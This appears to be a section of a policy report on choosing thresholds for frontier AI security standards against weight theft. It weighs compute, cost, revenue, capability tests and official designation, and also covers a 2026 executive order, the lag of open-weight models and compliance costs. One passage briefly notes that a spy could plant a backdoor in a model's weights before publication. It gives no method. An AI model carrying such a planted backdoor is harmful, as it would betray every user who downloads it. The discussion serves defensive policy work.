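People don't agree on what makes a model "frontier". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on rank among current models, dangerous abilities, training compute and combinations of these, and notes that some critics dismiss the term as hype. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends starting from the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare young companies might reasonably use revenue, while one meant to prevent cyberattacks should measure whether a model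 can carry them out.

A security standard also needs a test that can show early in training whether a model is covered, because a thief can take a partly trained model. If a developer learns only at the end of training that it needed stronger protection, it has already left the weights exposed for months.

| Test | Known before training ends? | Tracks danger? | How it ages | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
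| Training compute | Yes | Roughly | Badly, as methods improve and training runs grow | Distil another model, split a run or under-report |
| Training cost | Roughly | Roughly | The same money buys more computing each year | Creative accounting |
| Company revenue | Yes | No | Slowly | Delay sales |
| Measured capability | Only from early versions | Well, for the dangers tested | Models outgrow the tests | Submit a weakened version |
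| Rank among models | Only as a forecast | Partly | Moves by itself | Keep the best model secret |
| Designation by an official | Possibly | Depends on the official's information | Can keep up | Lobbying and favouritism |

### Training compute

A developer has to budget for chips before training starts, so it can estimate its training compute in advance. A cloud company that rents out the chips may be able to check the estimate. A threshold based on training compute would also burden few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

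A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Leading developers have doubled their training compute about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose the threshold is set at 10²⁶ operations, the amount a frontier model needs today. At that pace, a frontier model in two years would use 1.6 × 10²⁷, and many less advanced models would also have crossed the threshold. But if better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a developer could match today's frontier model in two years with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold.

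A government has to keep raising the threshold if it wants to cover only the leading models, but keep lowering it if it wants to cover every model capable of a particular harm. Raising it makes more sense for protocols against theft, because by the time a model falls below the threshold, a thief could probably download an equally good one.

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the focus on pre-training as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and from giving a finished model more computing power for each answer. California's law counts the operations used in later training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute-based regimes and found none that bases a duty on the computing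 power used to run a model.

The way compute is counted also gives developers some room to stay below the threshold. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and another 5 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write the training data. The new model is above the threshold if the operations used to write the data count, and below it otherwise. A company could also stay below the threshold by distilling a stronger model or dividing training between sites that report separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no regime has an independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

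The usual approach is to use compute as a first filter. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it excellent for that purpose and recommends adding capability tests. The California Report is more cautious and says that if governments use compute at all, they shouldn't use it alone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would rely on compute more heavily. It argues that capability tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for, so it would keep compute as the trigger and use the tests to adjust the threshold, which an expert panel would regularly revise.

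A crude threshold does little damage if crossing it triggers only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. But it would be a mistake to make a developer build a shielded data centre because of one number that is such a poor measure of what the model can do.

### Training cost and company revenue

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. A dollar threshold is easy to understand, but companies find it hard to agree on how to calculate the cost. The same training run can cost different amounts depending on whether the developer owns its chips, rents them, or gets them cheaply from an investor. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum buys more operations each year, so the threshold rises when measured in compute. This happens to suit a standard meant only for the most advanced models.

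Revenue is a worse guide to danger. The California Report advises against general measures of company size because small firms can develop very influential models, as DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Revenue is especially unhelpful for preventing theft, because a company that keeps its best model for its own research earns nothing from it directly, yet a rival state may want that very model.

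Revenue gives some idea of whether a company can pay for protection. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* tries to account for both danger and resources. It would define the covered developers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, annual revenue, and research and development spending. It would exempt start-ups and very small companies, based on either their revenue or their total research spending.

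The proposal gives no figures and doesn't explain how the tests would combine. If a developer had to pass all of them, the standard would cover very few companies, and a well-funded laboratory could avoid it by selling nothing. If passing any one were enough, it would cover many companies with no dangerous model. The exemption is ambiguous in the same way. A start-up with low revenue and billions of dollars in research spending would be exempt if low revenue alone qualified it, but not if it had to be small on both measures. Requiring both is clearly better for a security standard.

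### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring its danger. Full results are available only after training, although a developer can test earlier versions and forecast the final results.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In July 2026, British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, an advanced model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their benchmarks measured whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 had an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. It would have been covered if the pass mark were 30% but not if it were 50%. The scores don't determine which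 pass mark is right, so someone has to decide how much hacking ability is too dangerous to leave poorly guarded.

Tests also become outdated quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that models solved AISI's hardest hacking test in its first round. A solved test can still show that a model is above a fixed level of danger. But once most new models solve it, it no longer distinguishes the most advanced models from the rest, so testers need harder tasks before that happens.

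A developer could also avoid a threshold by weakening the tested skill, which would be welcome if it made the model safer. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found the model about as good as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. The cuts may have made some difference, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how well the model would have done without them. Either way, a regulator can't accept a developer's description of its own model in place of an independent test.

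### Executive Order 14409

The United States has tried a capability test. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others.

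The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

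The order does little as a security protocol. It calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when the government has access to a model, but designating a model does not oblige its developer to guard its own copies. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a related presidential memorandum of 5 June that directs defence and intelligence agencies to help industry improve the security of data centres and advanced AI, for example through shared information and joint testing. That help would be useful, but it would not set a standard for developers to meet.

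The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that was exceptionally good at biology or AI research could fall below the line, even though the companies' policies call for stronger security for models with those abilities. The strongest general models will probably qualify through their hacking skills, but specialised ones may not.

The White House said it had completed the framework by the August deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

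According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. During the government's review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

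This last piece of advice makes sense for testing a product but not for preventing theft. By the time a model is nearly ready for release, its weights may have been worth stealing for months. A model that a company never intends to sell, such as the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, might never reach the review.

The secrecy also means that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by engaging with the government, as hightechir notes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains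 hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covers.

The individual tasks may have to stay secret so that developers can't train their models on them, but the government could publish the kinds of ability that count and the approximate level that triggers a designation. A company that has to change buildings or hardware needs that information at least a year ahead.

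The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also says that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could create a new target for attackers. Neither concern makes the review a bad idea, but the second could work against the policy's aim of improving security.

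### Rank among current models

A standard could instead cover every model that matches or comes close to the best in the world. The line would then move as models improve, so legislators would never have to update a number. But a developer can't know during training what its competitors will release, and the best model may be one its owner has kept secret.

A model's rank also doesn't show how dangerous it is. A relative test would cover the five best models even if they were harmless, and it would leave out most of the 20 best even if all of them could help to shut down a power grid.

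For protection against theft, it makes more sense to compare a closed model with the best open-weight one, as the European code of practice does. Outsiders can test open-weight models, so they know where the line is, and a developer that plans to cross it can prepare before training. Testers would have to compare the models separately on each dangerous ability.

### Designation by an official

Every formula will miss some models, so some governments let an official add models by name. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, but according to the California Report, it also lets the regulator consider a model's size, training data, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a dangerous model that the numerical thresholds have missed.

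Events in the United States in June 2026 show how designation can go wrong. Ten days after the executive order ruled out using its framework for mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed short-lived export controls on Anthropic in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

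The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of the president, but the sequence of events supports much of its argument. A company that had just seen a competitor lose its products would find it hard to refuse a request. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, which the administration doesn't claim in the order. The Center accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to secret decisions that nobody can easily challenge. It wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to go to court.

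Designation is still useful in unusual cases, because an official can consider evidence that no formula anticipated. The official should have to apply published criteria and give reasons, at least in a confidential document that a judge can read. A designation should also expire unless the official renews it. Otherwise a company could remain covered long after its model was no longer among the most advanced.

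### Three developers, nine tests

Three invented developers show how much depends on the choice of test.

A company that earns $8 billion a year used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that is among the best in the world, including at hacking.

A start-up has raised $3 billion from investors but earns only $20 million a year. It spent $300 million and 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a closed model that is about as good as the rich company's. So far, the start-up uses its model only for its own research.

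A team of five people downloaded an open-weight model and trained it to hack. The training cost $200,000 and used 10²³ operations. The model now scores as well as the leading closed models on hacking tests but is ordinary at everything else. The team plans to publish it.

| Test | Rich company | Start-up | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
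| More than $100 million in training costs | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| High score for hacking | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Among the best models overall | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Better than any open-weight model | Covered | Covered | For hacking only, until it publishes |
| The August framework, as reported | Probably, if it takes part | Probably, if it takes part | Not covered once the model is open |
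| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Covered | Depends on the exemption | Not covered |
| Designation by an official | If the official acts | If the official acts | If the official acts |

The start-up is the most important case because a thief would gain as much from its model as from the rich company's, and its security is probably weaker. Only a revenue test like the one in the state laws exempts it, which is a good reason not to let low revenue alone excuse a company from protecting its weights.

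A small team that adjusts an existing model falls below the compute threshold because only its own training counts. A law could also count the operations used to train the original model, but it would then cover anyone who adjusted a large open-weight model at home.

The hacking test correctly classifies the team's model as dangerous, but protecting the weights would do little good. Once the team publishes them, nobody will need to steal them, and even before that, anyone with the same open-weight model and $200,000 could probably repeat the work. A standard against theft can therefore reasonably leave the team out. Rules for testing dangerous agents safely would still be useful, as would warnings to people who defend computer networks.

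A workable standard would probably use several tests in sequence. Planned compute would determine which developers have to notify the government and test their models during training. Developers would then have to apply strong protection if an early version of a model seemed likely to exceed the best open-weight model in a dangerous ability. An official could add a model that the compute test had missed, such as a small but unusually capable one. LawAI similarly favours combining compute thresholds with tiers of requirements and exemptions, and recommends that the law name a competent body to review the definitions periodically.

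This arrangement would be harder to follow than a single numerical threshold, and disputes over test results would be common. Developers close to the line would also have to pay for forecasts that might be wrong. But the expensive duties would depend on what a thief could gain from stealing the model.

### Limiting the assets, threats and time

Besides covering few models, a standard can be narrow in what it protects at each company. Even a rich company doesn't need to protect everything it owns equally. It may have a new model in training, last year's model on sale, and unpublished methods that it will use in the next model. A rule could require strong protection for the new model's weights and the most valuable methods, and ordinary business security for the rest.

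The standard should also specify which attackers a developer has to stop. Protection against crime syndicates may be enough for a while if the worry is that criminals will use a model to hack hospitals. But if a rival state might use the model to speed up its own AI research, the same weights need protection against a state. Requiring the higher level in both cases would be simpler, but in the first case developers would spend much of the money defending against states that have little reason to steal the model.

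Existing proposals use time limits less than any other kind. Protection should begin during training, as soon as a copy would be worth stealing, and decline when an open-weight model catches up. An annual review would be too slow, since a company could spend many months guarding a model that anyone could already match. A review every six months better fits the present pace of AI development.

The regulator should require tests of each dangerous ability before it allows a developer to relax security on a model, because a thief who copies the weights afterwards can keep them. The developer still has to prevent tampering for as long as customers rely on the model, even if nobody would bother to steal it. After the old weights have lost their value, it also has to keep protecting any methods that carry over to the next model.

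### Why leave out open-weight models?

Security protocols exclude open-weight models mainly because nobody can keep a published file secret. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain. It would be meaningless to order developers to guard weights they have already published, and banning publication would be a different and much more controversial policy.

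American law makes that policy difficult too. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless.

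The White House framework leaves out open models for practical reasons as well. It depends on companies that want good relations with the US government, and a consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Critics say leaving open models out could give Chinese developers an advantage, because they make many of the best ones. This is a reasonable worry about competition, but an American security rule could not have bound those developers.

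Open-weight models also have benefits. Users can run them privately, adapt them and study how they work, and no provider can withdraw them. The drawback is that nobody can recall a dangerous one.

Developers of open models still need good security to prevent tampering before release. If a spy planted a backdoor in the weights before publication, everyone who downloaded the model would get the backdoor. A developer that removes dangerous skills from a model before publishing it also has to guard any earlier version that still has them.

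### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

If open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, expensive security may seem pointless. The best evidence on how soon comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks. For each open model, it then looked for the closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

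On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had few of them, and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it measured. The result applies only to hacking, but other estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for a newer model on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*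 cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months.

The lag also persisted after a large advance by closed models in spring 2026. In its December update, AISI said the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well on three new networks as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier about five months earlier, in June.

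These figures measure the time from one release to another, so they understate how long a closed model needs protection. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up four to seven months after the release, the weights are worth guarding for seven to ten months. The period could be longer for a model that a company never releases.

The lag between closed and open models also depends partly on security, because a thief who published stolen weights would immediately eliminate it. It is therefore wrong to argue that closed models don't need guarding by assuming that open ones will catch up at a fixed speed.

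The value of the extra months depends on the danger. For hacking, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix security flaws before everyone else has comparable tools. For biological weapons, the delay helps only if governments use it to prepare, because the same ability will eventually be available to download. For AI research, a country could gain a large advantage by using a few months to build a still better model, and theft of the model would remove that advantage.

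A secure building or a more careful way of giving staff access can protect each new model in turn, so a developer can spread the cost over many models. Keeping a continual lead of about six months justifies this investment better than keeping a single secret for six months. If the lead fell to a few weeks, however, there would be little reason to defend released models against states, and strong protection would make sense mainly for models that companies keep to themselves.

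## What would the protocols cost, and would smaller developers be spared?

Nobody has published a full estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to protect itself against attacks by states. The available figures cover only some of the expenses, such as a building or an audit. They leave out the cost of slowing researchers down, which is probably the largest and has the least evidence behind it.

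### Buildings, staff and computing power

Nevo gives the highest published figure, tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites, without a breakdown. That figure seems to include the data centres themselves. A one-gigawatt AI data centre already costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of national AI capability, so much of Nevo's total would buy computing power that somebody might have wanted anyway. If shielding and special hardware added 5% to the cost of a site that size, the extra cost would be about $2 billion, but the 5% is only an assumption.

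Opening a site late is also expensive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Scaled proportionally, a three-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.25 billion. Developers therefore have a good reason to settle the security design before construction starts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 cyber and hardware security experts, concludes that building protections in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option.

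Guards and custodians would cost much less. Thiergart and colleagues want two cleared people in a shielded area at all times, which takes about ten employees. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, they would cost $3 million a year for each area.

Monitoring is more expensive because it uses computing power. At OpenAI's overhead of about 20%, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research computing would need roughly another $200 million to do the same work. Responding to an alarm also loses chip time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that this loss complicates the decision to contain an intruder during a training run.

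### What similar rules have cost

Two American programmes give some idea of what audits and paperwork cost. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers defence contractors that hold certain unclassified government information. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for government use.

Two compliance firms, Petronella Technology Group and Lazarus Alliance, reproduce the Pentagon's estimates for CMMC. For FedRAMP, Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (2016) gives the programme director's figures for four providers, and Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024) gives results from a later survey of 13 providers.

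| Requirement | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1, self-assessment | $5,977 a year for a small firm; $4,042 for a larger one | Pentagon estimate |
| CMMC Level 2, self-assessment | $37,196 over three years for a small firm; $48,827 for a larger one | Pentagon estimate |
| CMMC Level 2, outside certification | $104,670 over three years for a small firm; $117,768 for a larger one | Pentagon estimate |
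| FedRAMP approval, 2016 | $2.25 million on average, then $1 million a year | Four providers |
| FedRAMP approval, 2024 | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Survey of 13 providers |

The Pentagon's figures are low partly because they cover only the assessments. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon left out the cost of the safeguards at Levels 1 and 2 because contractors should already have paid for them under older rules. A white paper, *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors*, estimates that preparing for and implementing Level 2 costs from $40,000 to more than $250,000.

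The FedRAMP figures are also uncertain. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and providers counted costs in different ways. It also found little data on what anyone had spent. In the 2016 sample, about half of the initial cost went to engineering, and the rest went to the documents, outside assessors and reviews used to show that the providers were secure.

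These costs take a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. Outside certification at Level 2 costs a small contractor about $35,000 a year, or 1.7% of revenue if it earns $2 million. A contractor that earns $2 billion would pay about $39,000, or 0.002%. Neither programme shows what SL4 would cost, because both require weaker protection. But audits would be a minor expense for a company that trains frontier models, and extending them to every AI start-up would be hard to justify.

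### The price of slower research

Strict security changes researchers' daily work. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes staff waiting for approval to run experiments or use tools, hearing about fewer results from other teams, and being unable to use the newest models freely in their own work. The post argues that safety research might suffer more than other research because much of it involves probing the most capable model in many different ways.

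According to the same post, a company that stops trusting outside software has to write its own, and new internal tools may contain more undiscovered flaws than public ones with thousands of users. Some of the lost time might therefore improve security less than the company expects.

AI Lab Watch also considers slower development the main drawback of SL5, and thinks a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. The author says these views are impressions from conversations with security specialists. No developer has published a measurement of how much strict security slows its research.

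Even a modest slowdown in research would erode a developer's lead over time. A developer whose research ran 10% slower than a rival's would lose 1.2 months a year, so a five-month lead would last about four years. At 25% slower, it would last 20 months. If the leading American companies all accepted the same slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, but foreign developers would still catch up sooner. These losses have to be weighed against the risk of theft, which the protocols are meant to reduce.

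Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from advancing its models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 30 November 2026 in a sequel to a September essay that had called for slower AI development.

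Anthropic has not said how much of its six-week pause in pretraining is for security and how much is for alignment, so it is hard to tell how much delay to attribute to security. The company says no incident prompted the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

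The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Using its model, the group estimates a median postponement of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so a training run that starts six weeks late can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

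Both views can be right, because Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its competitors and Lifland was estimating the pace of the technology. A company could lose six weeks of sales to a rival without much delaying the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Each also has a reason to see the delay as he does, since Amodei was defending a costly decision and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown.

Restricting what researchers can do with a new model appears to slow research more than starting the model's training late does. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that if developers kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait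 would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their calculation also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that SL5's limits on access to the newest models would slow research more than a single pause like Anthropic's.

### How the burden could reach exempt firms

CMMC shows how a rule about sensitive information spreads through a supply chain. SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024) explains that CMMC applies to any contractor or subcontractor that will process, store or transmit the information on its own systems. Lazarus Alliance reproduces estimates that cover about 221,000 organisations, 74% of them small.

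A rule about frontier weights would apply to far fewer firms, because developers keep few copies of the weights and have strong reasons not to give them to subcontractors. But under the SL5 draft's supplier rules, a small manufacturer of network parts might still have to inspect its products and vet its engineers. It could refuse the contract, though it might then lose its largest customer.

After complaints about the draft rule, the Department of Defense decided in its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) that a firm that only lends staff to a contractor doesn't need its own assessment if the contractor provides all the processes, technology and facilities. A frontier standard could likewise exempt small suppliers that work entirely inside a developer's protected site.

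Limiting the protocols to the most advanced models can't spare a small company that holds a covered model's weights. If a start-up hosts the model on its own servers or modifies a copy there, that copy is as useful to a thief as the developer's. The start-up can avoid the burden by using the model over the internet or customising it through the developer's own service, because it then never holds the weights. Most small AI businesses already work this way.

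SL5 would hurt these businesses more than any audit would. The draft's ban on outside connections would cut them off from covered models. A small company whose product depended on a covered model would have to switch to a weaker one, even though the rule doesn't mention such companies.

Early access could also favour well-connected firms. The government's review under the June executive order can delay a new model by up to 30 days even for "trusted partners", and general release usually comes later still. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, lawyers advising companies on the order, point out that the delay does little competitive harm when everyone waits together, but does harm when a rival is a trusted partner or when the new model fixes a flaw that customers must put up with for another month. Small companies may then have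 to take engineers off other projects to work around it.

Hayes and colleagues also warn that voluntary terms tend to end up in government purchasing rules and customer contracts. Even when the law exempts a company from a standard, its customers can usually still ask for it. For example, a bank that reads about frontier security might send the same questionnaire to every AI supplier, including those with nothing worth stealing.

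The most successful small developers would bear some of the cost while they are still exempt. A start-up that expects to cross the threshold in two years would have to think about protected buildings and suitable chips now, or pay more to add the protection later. Investors might also press it to stay just below the threshold, particularly if crossing it brought all the duties at once.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

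Some critics suspect that leading developers want strict rules to keep out competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics soon complained of regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. OraCore's *Anthropic is right*, which favours a way to pause AI development, concedes that a coordinated slowdown could become "a cartel for incumbents".

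These complaints are mainly about pauses, but the leading companies have also helped write security standards. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 draft, while noting that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. A useful standard would be hard to write without such people, since few others know how frontier developers' systems work.

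The standard reply to the critics is that a frontier-only rule burdens only the companies they accuse of wanting it. A small developer would pay little or nothing while its largest competitors paid billions. Money is already a much higher barrier to entry than security. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites projections that a frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

The leading companies also don't behave as if strict security would give them an advantage. Anthropic narrowed its standard in 2025, and AI Lab Watch argues that no company plans for SL5 because adopting it alone would hurt that company. If expensive security kept competitors away, the richest developers would presumably be eager to adopt it.

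This reply is convincing for small developers far from the frontier, but less so for a challenger about to reach it. The leaders can spread the cost of a secure site over many models and large revenues, while a challenger may have one model and hardly any sales. The challenger probably also rents its computers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4, and if so, a rule requiring that level could force the challenger to build its own data centre or wait for a suitable service.

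Regulatory capture would most likely take the form of a standard that requires the security measures the leading companies have already built. Such a standard would cost those companies almost nothing and delay their challengers, while adding little protection against theft. A government can guard against this by specifying which attackers a developer must stop and letting the developer choose how.

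Security companies also have an interest in the outcome. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to frontier developers, and that their recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this conflict in mind. The recommendations may well be sound, but a government should not rely on audit companies for its cost estimates.

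### Ways to reduce the burden

*DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the Pentagon is introducing CMMC over three years, partly to limit the financial impact on small firms. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* reports that the purchasing rule will affect an estimated 1,104 small firms in its first year and 229,818 by its fourth. A contractor without the required certificate can't win the contract, and BDO expects no grace period.

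Three years would be too long for a frontier model, because open-weight models might match it well before the rule took full effect. Phasing in the duties by difficulty would make more sense. A newly covered developer could adopt basic access controls and monitoring immediately, then have a fixed period to reach the next level. IAPS similarly recommends a standard for data centres that starts with current best practice and later advances to protection against states. The drawback is that the developer's weights would be exposed in the meantime, and a start-up's first frontier model may be as attractive to thieves as any other developer's.

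Shared secure sites could reduce that exposure. If the government built the facilities Nevo proposes, a challenger could rent protected space instead of paying for a whole building. But developers could not train large models from scratch at the pilot sites, so the challenger would still need its own protection during training. The government would also have to choose the tenants, and should use published criteria to avoid favouring companies it already knows. A site that held several developers' models would be an especially valuable target for spies and saboteurs.

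There is a reasonable case for spending public money on security, because a theft could harm people far beyond the company. Nevo would use federal small-business research grants to make anti-tamper technology cheaper, and IAPS suggests grants and prizes for research on chip security and the prevention of weight theft. Thiergart proposes rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Those rewards would go mostly to the richest developers, who are the most likely to reach those levels. Paying for tools that anyone can use would be fairer. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted rated an open collection of trusted security tools, guidance and training as the most cost-effective priority.

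Small developers can start with free security guidance. NIST is preparing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular uses. The overlays are voluntary, and organisations can adopt whichever parts they want. In July 2026 NIST also published a draft on data centres, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares the threats with existing protections and proposes basic improvements, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

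The Foundation for American Innovation supports the overlay approach. Its review of widely used security standards found that they were not designed for AI training, so developers have to treat their sites as ordinary data centres or invent their own measures. A start-up that organised its security around the NIST catalogue, which the SL5 draft also uses, could add stricter measures as it grew without starting again.

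Voluntary guidance can become compulsory, though. The 110 requirements for CMMC Level 2 come from a NIST publication, and the Pentagon has made them a condition of its contracts. A frontier standard should therefore state that suppliers and customers with no access to weights or other protected secrets don't need certification. Private customers could still ask for it, but a small company could cite the statement when answering their questionnaires.

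Governments should also collect better cost data than the US did for FedRAMP. US law required a report on the costs and burdens specific to small cloud companies, according to FedRAMP, but GAO found that the White House budget office had given agencies no guidance on which costs to track. Covered developers and their suppliers should record their spending on the protocols and the research time they lose, in a common format, from the first year. Otherwise the government won't know whether the exemption is working until small firms have left the market.

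## Who would set the standards and check compliance?

Records of spending would show what a developer paid for security but not whether it works. Developers now mostly judge that for themselves, against standards they wrote. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines seven American regimes that make private companies adopt common security standards, looking for alternatives. It also draws on interviews with experts from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry.

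### Lessons from other industries

Government agencies or industry groups set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that a regime needs: a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it; clear security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile. Regimes in which any of these elements was weak had less compliance and more security gaps.

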